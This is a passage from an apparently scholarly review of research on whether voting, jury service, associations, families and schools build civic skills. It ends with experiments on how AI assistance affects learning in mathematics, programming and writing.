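Official records show who voted, so researchers who study voting don't have to rely on self-reports. People who vote in one election are much more likely to vote in the next, but that could be because the same people are always interested in politics. To find out whether voting itself makes people more likely to vote again, researchers need something random that gets some people to the polls once.

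They usually use an encouragement, such as a letter. Its effect on the election it was meant for is called the upstream effect, and its effect on a later election is the downstream effect. If the letter influences later turnout only by getting people to vote the first time, then

effect of voting once on voting later = downstream effect ÷ upstream effect.

Coppock and Green, in *Is Voting Habit Forming?* (2016), applied this to an experiment in Michigan. Before a low-interest primary election in August 2006, researchers sent some households a letter listing which of the residents and their neighbours had voted in the past, and promised to send an updated list after the election. The letter raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points.

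In the August 2008 primary, having voted in 2006 raised turnout by an estimated 12.5 percentage points. Since the letter had raised 2006 turnout by 8.3 points, this implies that 2008 turnout was about 1.04 points higher among people who had received the letter (12.5% of 8.3), or roughly ten extra voters per 1,000. The standard error is 3.9 points, so the true effect of having voted could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 20 points. The estimate applies only to people who voted in 2006 because of the letter, not to those who always vote or who ignored its threat.

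The division assumes that the letter did not directly bring anyone to the polls in 2008. If five of those ten extra voters came because they still remembered the letter, the effect of having voted falls to about 6 points. After a similar experiment in 2007, the researchers sent a random sample of recipients a reminder just before the November 2008 election. It changed turnout by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. This suggests that remembering the letter had little effect, although any letter has less room to raise turnout in a presidential election because so many people vote anyway.

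The Michigan habit also seems to have been one of voting in August primaries more than of voting in general. With all the letters in the 2006 experiment combined, voting that August raised turnout in the August primaries of 2008, 2010 and 2012 by 13.5, 12.6 and 8.9 points. The estimates for the November elections in the same years were 0.9, 4.3 and 1.1 points, none of them clearly different from zero. In November 2008 this was partly because more than nine in ten of these people would have voted anyway. The later Novembers left a little more room for an increase, so high turnout doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

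Coppock and Green also used birthdays. An American who turns 18 just before an election can vote in it, while someone a few days younger has to wait, and the two should otherwise be much alike. In fifteen states, voting in 2008 raised the chance of voting in 2012 by about 12 points among people near the cut-off. The researchers still detected effects twenty years after a first election, but the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, and some of the older estimates are too large to believe. For people who could first vote in 1998, the estimated effect on turnout in 2012 was 99 points, and in Florida it was more than 100, which is impossible. The method divides by recorded turnout in the first election. Hardly any 18-year-olds vote in midterm elections, and state records miss the earlier votes of people who have moved in since, so this number can be much too small, which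 makes the estimate too large.

People might also vote again because campaigns contact past voters more, rather than because they learned anything from voting. Coppock and Green found little sign of this. The effects were about as large in states where presidential candidates hardly campaign as elsewhere. In a later Wisconsin experiment, people who had received the neighbours letter got more campaign post afterwards, but almost no extra phone calls and no extra visits, the contacts that raise turnout most.

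### A vote to end a dictatorship

Little is at stake in a Michigan primary. Chile's plebiscite of October 1988, by contrast, decided whether General Pinochet would rule for another eight years, and he lost. The government closed the electoral register on 30 August without warning, and only people who had already turned 18 could be on it, so those who turned 18 after that date could not vote in the plebiscite.

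Kaplan, Saltiel and Urzúa (2022), in *Voting for Democracy*, compared the two groups decades later. They left out people who had turned 18 in the last eight weeks, because many had not had time to register. Being old enough raised registration for the plebiscite by 66 points, turnout in the 2013 presidential election by 5.2 points and turnout in 2017 by 2.9 points. To estimate the effect of having voted, they divided the later turnout effects by the effect on voting in 1988, as Coppock and Green do. Nearly everyone who registered in 1988 also voted, so that effect was about 65 points, which gives roughly 8 points for 2013 (5.2 ÷ 0.65) and 4.5 for 2017. In an earlier version of the study, Kaplan, Saltiel and Urzúa (2019) put the effects of being old enough at only 3 and 1.8 points, so the estimates seem to depend a good deal on how the researchers draw the comparison.

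Chile's plebiscite seems to have mattered so much because it brought in so many voters at once, including many who had left school early. Kaplan and colleagues do not think a momentous vote makes a deeper impression on voters than an ordinary one. Per person who actually voted, the plebiscite's effect was not reliably larger than that of the 1989 or 1993 elections. Being just old enough for one of the later presidential elections had little or no effect on turnout in the 2010s, mainly because few 18-year-olds registered for those elections.

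Until 2009, Chileans who had registered stayed on the register permanently and faced fines if they did not vote. By then, the slightly older group had voted in the plebiscite and in an average of 2.28 more elections after it than the younger group. Chile then registered everybody automatically and made voting voluntary, so differences in registration can't explain the gap in 2013. The gap is better read as the lasting effect of about twenty years of extra, mostly compulsory practice. The habit of voting does survive when compulsion ends, but only weakly. Counting the plebiscite, the extra practice came to roughly three votes per person, so the 5.2-point gap in 2013 works out at a little under two points for each extra vote.

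### Practice that does not spread

For self-government, higher turnout matters less than what else voting might lead people to do, such as follow the news, join a tenants' association or learn how the council works. If voting had these effects, even a small habit of voting could start a civic education.

Holbein and Rangel (2020), in *Does voting have upstream and downstream consequences?*, looked for such consequences in large surveys of young people in two countries, again comparing those on either side of a birthday cut-off. In some cases the older group had gained the right to vote, and in others the law required them to vote. Both changes raised turnout a lot, but neither noticeably affected political interest, political knowledge, social awareness or membership of organisations, before the election or in the months and years after it.

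In *Is Voting Transformative?*, Holbein, Rangel and colleagues (2023) combined a survey of young Americans with all the studies they could find that isolated the effect of voting on wider attitudes and behaviour. People who had been induced to vote were no different in these respects from similar people who had not been. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small average effects.

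These results also narrow down why voting becomes a habit. Coppock and Green suggest that a first vote might make people more interested in politics, strengthen their sense of duty or familiarize them with the procedure. If interest doesn't rise, familiarity looks more likely. A first-time voter learns where the polling station is and that she won't be embarrassed there. None of these researchers measured familiarity, so this is a guess, but it would explain why the habit in Michigan appeared only in August elections.

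The lack of any wider effect is another reason to doubt Mill's claim that any participation is useful. It doesn't undermine his account of jurors and parish officers, because a voter, unlike them, can decide alone and tell nobody. It also supports the view that a voting agent would take little practice away from most voters. But the evidence doesn't show what would happen in a country where nobody had voted for thirty years, because every young person in these studies lived among people who voted.

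### Rehearsals

Schools often hold mock elections to give students practice. Swedish schools have done so since at least the 1960s, and the government sends them ballot papers, voting booths and teaching material to make the event resemble a real one. In *Practice Makes Voters?*, Öhrvall and Oskarsson (2018) matched the list of participating upper-secondary schools to official records of who voted in the 2010 parliamentary election. Their data covered about 900,000 people who had been at school in an election year between 1998 and 2010.

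People whose schools had held a mock election were 0.9 percentage points more likely to vote in 2010. But schools could choose whether to take part, and the ones that did had students with better marks and richer parents. Once Öhrvall and Oskarsson allowed for such differences, the gap shrank to 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. About 69% of students at participating schools cast a mock vote, so dividing 0.2 by 0.69 gives an effect of roughly 0.3 points for each student who did. The upper end of the margin of error for that estimate is about 0.7 points.

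The result was the same for students from poorer and richer homes. It was also the same for the European Parliament election of 2009, in which only 45.5% of Swedes voted, so it probably can't be explained by high turnout leaving little room for improvement. Because the study wasn't an experiment, an unmeasured difference between the schools could be hiding an effect. For that to be so, students at the schools that took part would have to have been less likely to vote, for some other reason, than students elsewhere with similar marks and parents. That seems a bit unlikely, given that the students decided whether to hold the mock election.

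Turnout may also be the wrong thing to measure. Danish mock elections come with three weeks of set activities, and evaluations described by Öhrvall and Oskarsson found gains in political knowledge and in students' confidence that they could understand politics. In a randomised trial of an election-based course in American high schools, students reported feeling better able to cast an informed vote and having a stronger sense of civic duty. So rehearsal can teach something, at least by the students' own account, but it has not been shown to change how people behave years later. The Swedish students also experienced a real election whether or not their school staged a mock one, so the mock vote may have had little to add.

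### Deciding with strangers

Juries are the closest thing to an experiment on the kind of practice that Mill and Tocqueville had in mind. John Gastil and colleagues used court and voting records to see whether jurors voted more often after their service than before it. In *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (2002), they compared jurors in a Washington State county who had reached a verdict in a criminal trial with people who had been seated in the jury box but had not reached one. The second group were either alternates, who hear the evidence in case another juror drops out, or jurors whose trial ended early or whose jury could not agree. The jurors who had reached a verdict were more likely than the others to vote afterwards, allowing for how often they had voted before.

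*The Jury and Democracy* (2010), by Gastil and other colleagues, extended the work to seven states. Criminal jury service again raised turnout, mainly among people who had seldom voted. Civil jury service had no overall effect on turnout, which fits poorly with Tocqueville's view that civil juries taught citizens more than criminal juries did.

Studies of jury service and voting are only partly experimental. Courts summon people more or less at random, but lawyers then reject some of them and others get themselves excused. Jurors have no say, however, in whether a defendant suddenly pleads guilty mid-trial, so those whose trials end that way are a fairly good comparison group for jurors who reach a verdict, though trials that end early may also be duller. Juries that cannot agree are a worse comparison group, since their members may have been stubborn to begin with. Both are still much better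 than people who were never called, and official voting records don't depend on anyone's memory.

A 2014 follow-up by Valerie Hans, Gastil and Traci Feller found that civil jurors did vote more afterwards if their jury had twelve members or had to be unanimous. Both rules make it harder to ignore a dissenter, so the finding is consistent with the idea that people learn from having to persuade each other. But the researchers compared several kinds of case after the overall result had shown no effect, and such comparisons sometimes produce a pattern by chance.

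Voting in August mostly led to more voting in August, but jury service seems to have carried over to a different activity. People who had decided a burglary case, for example, seem to have become more likely to vote, though nobody in the jury room had asked them to. The effect was only on turnout, however, and these records can't show whether former jurors also weigh evidence better, as Tocqueville claimed.

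In deliberative events, people discuss public issues without having to reach a verdict. James Fishkin and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), followed up one such event, America in One Room. In September 2019, about 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing national issues in moderated small groups and questioning experts. A year later, around the presidential election, they differed from a control group in both how they intended to vote and how they said they had voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting rise in political engagement that began with the weekend.

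That is a long time for four days of talk to have an effect. But people could decline the invitation to Dallas, and those who chose to spend a weekend discussing immigration and health care may have been more ready than the controls to become engaged. A change in how people voted also doesn't show that their judgement improved. The event provided free travel, briefing papers and national publicity, which no housing association can offer.

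### What might separate the practices that teach

Four features could explain why some of these practices changed people more widely than others: whether the decision had real consequences, whether people had a voice, how often they repeated the task, and who they did it with.

| Practice | Real consequences | Speaking and giving reasons | Repetition | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff meetings (Wu and Paluck) | Slight | Yes | Six weekly meetings | Less deference; in China, more reported participation |
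| Voting in the US (Coppock and Green) | Yes, but one vote among many | No | One extra vote to begin with | More voting, often only in similar elections |
| Chile's plebiscite (Kaplan and colleagues) | Yes, but one vote among many | No | Two or three extra votes | Slightly more voting decades later |
| First votes of young people (Holbein and colleagues) | Yes, but one vote among many | No | Usually one extra vote | No wider change |
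| Swedish mock elections (Öhrvall and Oskarsson) | None | Sometimes, in school debates | Usually once | No change in turnout |
| Criminal juries | Large | Yes | One trial | More voting by people who seldom voted |
| America in One Room | None directly | Yes | One weekend | Reported engagement and voting |

*Voice* has the best support. Changes extended beyond the task only where people had to speak to each other. The staff meetings were a randomised test of this, and both groups had much the same information. The rest of the pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers measured different things in different people.

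The studies don't clearly show that *real consequences* matter as much as the philosophers expected. The staff meetings and the Dallas weekend seem to have changed people who decided very little, although Mill thought people need some prospect of using their thinking. A defender of Mill could reply that a national vote gives each person almost no influence, whereas a seamstress who says where the finished sleeves should go may see them there the next day. Perhaps consequences matter when people can notice them. This remains a guess, because none of these studies compared binding decisions with advisory ones while keeping everything else the same.

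*Repetition* is also untested. Nobody randomly assigned people to different numbers of meetings, and the Chilean figures combine the effect of a first vote with the effect of the later votes the law required. Serving on one trial seems to be enough to affect some jurors, so repetition can't be necessary for every kind of change. It may well be necessary for skills such as reading a set of accounts, which few people learn in a weekend.

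The evidence is weakest for *company*, although step 2 depends on it. Wherever people spoke, they also had company, so the two effects can't be separated. More importantly, the company was mostly other beginners. The jurors had a judge and the people in Dallas had moderators, but no study here compared newcomers who worked beside an experienced colleague with newcomers who had only each other.

The experiments support only a narrower version of step 1, the claim that people acquire civic competence largely by practice. Having a voice in a group can make people less deferential and perhaps more active, and voting once makes people somewhat more likely to vote again. It is still unclear how much competence comes from practice and how much from lessons, parents or temperament, because hardly any participants in these studies had to demonstrate their skills.

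Researchers could run a better test without much difficulty on committees and citizens' panels that have more volunteers than seats. These bodies could fill their seats by lot, and the volunteers who were not chosen would be a proper comparison group because they were just as keen to serve. After a year, researchers could give both groups the file of an unfamiliar dispute that contains a misleading quotation and leaves out a tenant's side. Judges who don't know who served would then assess how they handle it. The trial could also vary whether committees control a binding budget or only advise, and whether newcomers sit beside a veteran. It would need many committees, because members of the same committee influence each other and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent people. Associations that cannot fill their seats would have to be left out, though they may be the ones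 most tempted to hand the work to a machine.

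## Long-term studies of citizens, families and associations

Until someone runs that trial, the best evidence about associations comes from following people who join and leave them by choice. These studies take years, and because they don't assign people at random, those who join may have been different from the start. Studies of families face a similar problem, because parents give their children genes as well as an upbringing.

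### Schools or pools

For half a century, surveys have found that members of associations are more interested in politics than other people. Followers of Tocqueville take this as a sign that associations are schools of democracy, but associations may instead be pools that attract people who were already interested. Van Ingen and van der Meer (2015) tried to separate the two explanations in *Schools or Pools of Democracy*, using a yearly Dutch panel survey.

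The surveys covered eleven kinds of association, including sports clubs, trade unions and churches, but not political parties. People counted as active if they had taken part in an activity or done voluntary work in the past year. Paying a subscription was not enough. Across three successive surveys, 29% of people were never active and 26% always were. About 8% were joiners, who were inactive in the first survey and active in the next two. Leavers were active only in the first.

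The researchers then fitted a straight line to each person's political engagement over four surveys. Future joiners should start higher than people who never join if associations are pools, and should also improve faster after joining if associations are schools. The people who never joined show what would have happened anyway, which matters because political interest was falling in the panel as a whole. Similarly, leavers should start lower than those who stay if associations are pools, and decline faster after leaving if associations are schools.

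| | Never active | Joiners (difference) | Always active (difference) | Leavers (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People they discuss politics with (0–5), at the start | 2.00 | +0.48 | +0.56 | +0.30 |
| Change per year | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Political interest (0–10), at the start | 5.50 | +0.47 | +0.72 | −0.11 |
| Change per year | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.04 | −0.01 |

All differences are relative to people who were never active, before any statistical adjustment. Joiners gained an extra 0.08 discussion partners a year, the only difference in yearly change that is clearly different from zero. At that rate, they would need six years to gain as much as the head start they had before joining, and they did not discuss politics any more often. Joiners also started higher on political efficacy (the sense that one understands politics and can influence it) and on political action, such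 as contacting an official or joining a protest, but neither rose faster after they joined. Education, age and personality explained a good part of the head starts.

People who left associations had been less engaged than those who stayed even before they left, and their engagement did not decline faster afterwards. Van Ingen and van der Meer count this as a second failure for the idea that associations are schools of democracy. It is weaker evidence than the test on joiners, because leavers would also show no decline if associations had taught them something that lasted.

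The plausible range for joiners' extra gain in political interest is about −0.02 to 0.15 points a year, so the study could have missed an extra gain of nearly half a point over three years. It also detected no extra gain when the average membership was 2.5 years instead of 1.5.

These findings are strong evidence against the hope that any club will teach its members democracy, but weaker evidence against the claim about committees. An active member could be the club's treasurer or someone who plays football on Sundays, and too few people changed status for the researchers to analyse each kind of association separately. The researchers note that serving at the bar is unlikely to teach what chairing a meeting does. They also didn't measure skills, so a new member of the tenants' committee who learned that a certain plumber's estimates always rise would not have scored any higher on interest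 in national politics.

If associations are mostly pools of people who are already engaged, members lose less civic education than step 1 implies when a machine takes over the work. They might still lose a place to meet other engaged people. Van Ingen and van der Meer accept that associations can mobilise such people and monitor governments.

### What parents pass on

Part of the difference between joiners and other people goes back to childhood. In 1965 the political scientist M. Kent Jennings and his colleagues began interviewing 1,669 American high-school seniors and, separately, their parents. The separate interviews matter because teenagers often misjudge what their parents think. The researchers interviewed the students again in 1973, 1982 and 1997. By 1997 the students were about fifty, and many had children old enough to take part.

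Parents and children agreed most about which party they supported, and much less about most other political matters. In *Politics across Generations* (2009), Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers found a similar pattern between the former students and their own children. The resemblance was stronger in families that often talked about politics, and children who took on their parents' views early changed less as young adults. This fits step 2 because it suggests that transmission depends on contact, although party loyalty, which is passed on most reliably, takes no skill.

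Children could also vote like their parents partly because they inherit traits that may affect how much they care about politics. Researchers can check this by studying adoptees, who get their genes from one set of parents and their upbringing from another. If adoptees' voting resembles that of their birth parents, the cause lies before birth or very soon after it, and if it resembles that of their adoptive parents, the cause is something about the home.

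*Pre-Birth Factors, Post-Birth Factors, and Voting* (Cesarini, Johannesson and Oskarsson, 2014) used turnout records for a large sample of Swedish adoptees and both sets of parents. Adoptees were more likely to vote if their birth parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home mattered more for adoptees whose birth mothers did not vote. Adoptive parents' education was also related to whether the child voted, although they shared no genes. *Persistent Inequalities* (Oskarsson, Ahlskog and colleagues, 2022) again found that both sets of parents mattered, using data on the whole Swedish population. *Like parent, like child*, a blog post that appears to describe the same research, puts the number of adoptees at more than 10,000.

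Researchers usually have no data on adoptees' birth parents, so they have to infer the birth parents' influence by comparing adoptive families with ordinary ones, as the online appendix to *The Role of Pre- and Post-Birth Factors in the Transmission of Political Engagement* explains.

Even the Swedish design has weaknesses. If adoption agencies placed children with families that resembled their birth parents, the influence of the birth parents would be hard to separate from that of upbringing. Agencies also screen adoptive parents, so few of these children grew up in very bad homes, and upbringing could have a larger effect in the general population. "Upbringing" here covers everything that comes with a home, including the neighbourhood and the school.

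Still, this is the best evidence in these studies for step 2, because it shows that older people pass on a tendency to vote to younger ones without passing on genes. A child who goes along to the polling station may pick up a habit or a sense of duty, both of which are close to civic responsibility. But nobody has done a comparable study of whether adoptees can read a budget or run a meeting. Such a study would be especially useful for tacit knowledge, which children of committee members may absorb from years of hearing their parents complain about the committee over dinner.

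### Whether school can stand in for family

If parents who have handed their civic work to machines have less to teach their children about it, schools are the obvious replacement. Neundorf, Niemi and Smets (2016), in *The Compensation Effect of Civic Education on Political Engagement*, asked whether civics lessons make up for a home where nobody talks about politics. They used a Belgian panel that surveyed pupils in 2006, when they were about sixteen, and again in 2008 and 2011. They scored political engagement from 1 to 5, based on how often pupils followed the news, how interested they were in politics and how often they discussed it with friends.

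The paper treats its starting level, 1.27, as the average at age fourteen, but pupils actually averaged 2.65 in 2006. The figures are consistent only if the model counts age from birth. If it does, one extra step on a four-step scale of political talk with parents went with 0.38 points more engagement at sixteen and 0.21 at twenty-one. For lessons about parliament, elections and similar subjects, the figures were 0.22 and 0.14, though that drop could be due to chance. Group projects with a shared grade went with almost no difference at sixteen (0.03 points) but with 0.21 points more engagement at twenty-one, as much as talking with parents.

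The projects didn't have to be about politics. Working with other people toward a result they all had to accept may have taught pupils something that showed only later, which would support step 1 and fit the experimental evidence that having a voice matters. But nobody assigned pupils to projects at random, and the analysis covers fewer than half of the original 6,330 pupils, because the rest missed a later survey. Neither an open classroom, where pupils felt free to disagree with the teacher, nor visits to parliament had a clear effect.

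"Compensation" can mean two things. School might help pupils from unpolitical homes more than it helps others. The Belgian evidence for this is poor, because none of the terms that test for it is clearly different from zero, and Neundorf and colleagues rely instead on predicted curves for pupils at the extremes. Or school might help everyone, so that a pupil from an unpolitical home ends up better off than she would have been otherwise. The Belgian results fit this weaker meaning, which is all that step 4 needs, since a substitute for lost practice doesn't have to help the worst-off most.

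Neundorf and colleagues repeated the analysis with the American students from Jennings's panel, who could be followed to age fifty. A civics course seemed to help students who rarely discussed politics at home, but hardly helped those from very political families. Among students from less political homes, those who hadn't taken a civics course took until about age thirty to catch up with those who had. Both groups reached the level of students from political families only at around fifty. So people can make up for a poor start, but it may take thirty years, and these people spent those years in a country where many others still did civic work.

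Results from the Netherlands are less encouraging. Dutch schools sort children at about twelve into tracks that lead to vocational training, professional colleges or university. In *Track Differences in Civic and Democratic Engagement During Secondary Education*, Van de Werfhorst, ten Dam and colleagues (2025) followed 1,494 pupils for up to four years, starting in October of their first year of secondary school. They asked about trust in institutions, interest in social issues and whether pupils meant to vote at eighteen. They also gave pupils a six-question test of political knowledge, the closest any of these panels comes to measuring competence.

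On average, pupils gained only 0.16 of a correct answer a year. Pupils in the academic track were more engaged than those in the vocational track, but most of the gap existed within weeks of the start, before the tracks could have had much effect. The main exception was trust, where the gap grew by about 0.2 standard deviations over the four years. Schools that taught the tracks together in the first year had smaller gaps, again from the start. Herman van de Werfhorst told the University of Amsterdam that these mixed classes hardly seem to reduce the differences.

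Pupils' political knowledge rose by about 0.4 standard deviations when they moved up a track and fell by about 0.3 when they moved down, which hints that schooling itself matters. But a pupil who starts to do better in general may both move up and learn more about politics. Moving up was also associated with less trust in institutions. Because every pupil in the study went to school, the study can't show what they would have known without schooling.

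A better test of schools as a substitute would compare pupils from before and after a change in what schools have to teach. Van de Werfhorst suggested comparing pupils from different periods to see whether the Dutch law requiring schools to teach citizenship has worked. If pupils under the new rules were also better at handling an unfamiliar local dispute, step 4 would look much weaker. So far, the evidence shows that schools can raise interest and knowledge somewhat, but not that they can teach a sixteen-year-old to do what the tenants' committee did each autumn.

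### When paid staff replaced members

Associations handed over much of their work long before AI. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), the political scientist Theda Skocpol describes how American federations such as the Odd Fellows, the Grange (a farmers' organisation) and the Parent-Teacher Association used to work. Local members elected officers and sent delegates to state and national conventions. Skocpol found nearly sixty associations that had at some time enrolled at least one per cent of American men or women. A farmer could start by taking the minutes in his lodge, later chair it and eventually speak at a state convention, sometimes alongside his town's doctor or banker.

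From the 1960s, groups run by professionals took over much of the lobbying. Their staff, often in Washington or New York, did research, spoke to journalists and politicians, and raised money from foundations and by post. Some of these groups had no members. Skocpol argues that this change happened because many educated people no longer wanted to join lodges that excluded women or black people, more women had paid jobs, and television and computerised mailing lists let groups reach the public without local branches.

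She sees gains as well as losses in this change. The new groups won rights for people whom many of the old federations had shut out, but she thinks they are worse at winning support for measures that benefit most people. Her example of an old federation that did this is the American Legion, a veterans' association with branches across the country. It helped draft the GI Bill of 1944 and get it passed, and the law paid for millions of veterans to study or train.

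For step 4, the professionals replaced the lobbying but not the training. Someone who posts a cheque to an environmental group gets no practice in chairing a meeting. Members could still practise elsewhere. In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady asked Americans where they wrote letters, planned meetings and gave speeches. Work offered the most chances, but mainly to people with good jobs and a long education, while churches spread them more evenly. These substitutes probably reached fewer farmers and factory workers than the lodges had.

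Skocpol's evidence comes from one country over decades in which television, suburbs and women's work also changed, so no one can say how much of the change in civic life came from the associations. She also counts members and branches more than she measures skills. If van Ingen and van der Meer are right, the lodges may have mostly attracted people who were already capable. But both accounts could be right, because their study is about joining an association and Skocpol's is about the series of offices members could rise through.

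Local organizing has since recovered, which is hard to reconcile with a gloomy reading. In *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (2012), Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson counted roughly a thousand local groups that conservatives had set up within about two years. Skocpol and others found that opponents of Donald Trump did much the same after the 2016 election, with middle-aged women often in the lead. Plenty of Americans could still start a group, find a meeting place and keep people coming after forty years of professional advocacy.

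Many of the founders were old enough to have learned civic skills from jobs, churches and school committees, so their success supports the idea that other activities can sustain those skills. We can infer less from it about people who grow up after those activities have also changed. Founding a group with people who agree with you is also easier than deciding whose repairs come first.

### When the state took over

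Professionals can also displace people by running things for them. Officials have often assumed that people who share a forest or a canal will ruin it unless an outside authority controls them. Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in *Crowding Out Citizenship* (2000) that policies based on this assumption can make it come true. People who have no say over the rules have little reason to work out better ones and may stop following rules for one another's sake.

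An earlier paper by Ostrom and Roy Gardner, *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (1993), explains how this can happen on irrigation canals in Nepal. Farmers near the top of a canal can take as much water as they like, which leaves little for those at the bottom. But where the dam is made of stones and branches, floods damage it every year, and the farmers at the top need everyone's labour to repair it. The farmers at the bottom can therefore insist on a fair share of the water. If an agency builds a concrete dam, the farmers at the top no longer need that labour and can stop sharing.

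Ostrom and her colleagues compared more than a hundred irrigation systems in Nepal and found that those run by farmers generally got more water to the bottom of the canal than those run by the government, even though the farmers' dams were cruder. The government may have taken on more difficult sites, although the researchers tried to allow for differences such as size and terrain.

The farmers at the bottom lose bargaining power here, though they may be as skilled as ever. The five tenants who kept quiet about damp are in a similar position once the agent has sensors in the walls.

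*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000), by Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis, reports an experiment in Colombian villages that gives some support to Ostrom's point about motivation. Villagers played a game about how much firewood to collect from a shared forest. Some groups could talk between rounds, while others faced an official limit with only a small chance of inspection. The limit worked at first, but people under it then became more selfish, and the groups that could talk did better. The experiment shows that weak outside control can undermine cooperation within an afternoon, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts or that anyone lost a skill.

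Nepal's forests are a longer case, in which local management was weakened and later recovered. The government nationalised the forests in 1957, and Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists Nepal among the countries where nationalisation undermined villagers' own arrangements. The government began to hand control back in the late 1970s, and a 1993 law gave user groups firm rights. Around twenty thousand groups now manage forests, and many have elected committees that set rules and handle money.

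Villagers were able to resume self-management after twenty to thirty-five years, but the break was not complete. Officials were few and the forests were large, so many villagers probably kept making informal rules, and older people remembered how things had worked before. Aid agencies and forestry staff also helped set up the new groups. As with the Polar Inuit, recovery depended partly on someone having kept the skill.

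### A machine instead of a staff

An AI agent differs from Skocpol's professionals and Ostrom's officials in ways that affect how much people would lose and how easily they could recover it.

When a federation hires staff, fewer people have the skill, but it survives. A lobbyist can train an assistant, quit to start a rival group or explain to a branch secretary how a congressional committee works. If an AI agent does the lobbyist's job, there may be no one who has the skill. People who wanted to relearn it would then depend on records or on groups that never delegated the work.

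Agents also differ from professionals in cost. A national federation could afford professionals, but a building of sixty flats or a village football club mostly could not, so small associations kept giving people practice when the large ones stopped. Agents may be cheap enough for all of them. According to *Voice and Equality*, people also got practice at work by drafting letters and planning meetings. Americans who lost their lodges could therefore still learn at the office. Agents can do those office tasks too. A generation that hands over both kinds of work at once would have fewer places left to learn, and none of the historical cases shows what happens then.

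Other differences favour the machine. Nepal's government took away villagers' legal control of their forests, whereas the tenants keep the right to overrule their agent or get rid of it. The tenants may therefore find it easier to recover their skills, because they don't have to win back a right first.

Agents might undo part of the change that Skocpol describes. Federations came to rely on professionals partly because somebody had to manage mailing lists, follow legislation and write briefings. If an agent did this work for a few dollars, a branch of thirty volunteers could run a campaign that once needed an office in Washington. Whether the volunteers learned anything would depend on whether they still met to decide what to campaign for and who would speak to the council.

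## Experiments on AI help, learning and responsibility

Experiments can partly answer whether those volunteers would learn anything while an agent did some of their work. Researchers give AI help with a task to some people but not others, then test both groups without it. Most of these experiments use schoolwork, programming or business writing, which are easy to mark. A few deal with honesty, quarrels or political knowledge, which are closer to a committee's work.

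### Mathematics with and without the answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. It took place in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, in about fifty classes that each had four ninety-minute sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some pupils practised mathematics problems without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, and some with a guarded version that gave hints but not the answer (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*). All then sat an exam without AI.

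During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with the guarded one scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the guarded chatbot's users did about as well as those pupils. Its hints therefore prevented most of the harm but didn't teach anything extra. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that pupils with AI overestimated how much they had learned.

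A guarded agent for the tenants' association might show a new committee member three quotations for the lift and ask her which one leaves out the wiring. If the Turkish result carries over, she would learn about as much as she would by comparing them alone, so delegating the task would not take away her chance to learn. But the committee would have to choose that agent over one that ranks the quotations in a minute.

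### Programmers and an unfamiliar tool

Experienced adults can miss out on learning in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers, 48 of whom had been coding for at least four years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

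Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size is 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical programmer without AI did better than about three-quarters of those who had it. Programmers with the assistant finished the programming task in about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

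The AI users fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults in code, a skill they would need to check the AI's work. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into only one. Finding faults in code is a bit like spotting a bad budget, so the result is also relevant to step 5.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

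| How they used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

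The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%, so they account for the whole loss. But nobody assigned people to these groups, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able, in which case they might have scored even higher without AI. The 86% in the last row means little because it comes from only two people.

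The groups in the first and last rows both let the machine write the code, but one of them then spent a few more minutes asking questions about it. A committee that let a machine write its budget could also ask questions about it afterwards.

In an early pilot of this study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter of a new sample still did. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will keep practising by hand. Committee members who agree to draw up a practice budget without AI may well use it anyway.

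### When AI taught more than practice

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, got the opposite result with writing. In their first experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing. One group then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter alone, a second practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the principles, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

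People who had practised with AI put in less effort but wrote better letters afterwards, scoring 5.01 out of ten against 4.53 for those who had practised alone. The difference, 0.38 standard deviations, was just as large a day later. GPT-4o scored the letters, though human raters and a competing model gave similar marks. When other people chose which applicant they would rather interview, the AI group's letters won 54% of their comparisons and the solo group's won 50%.

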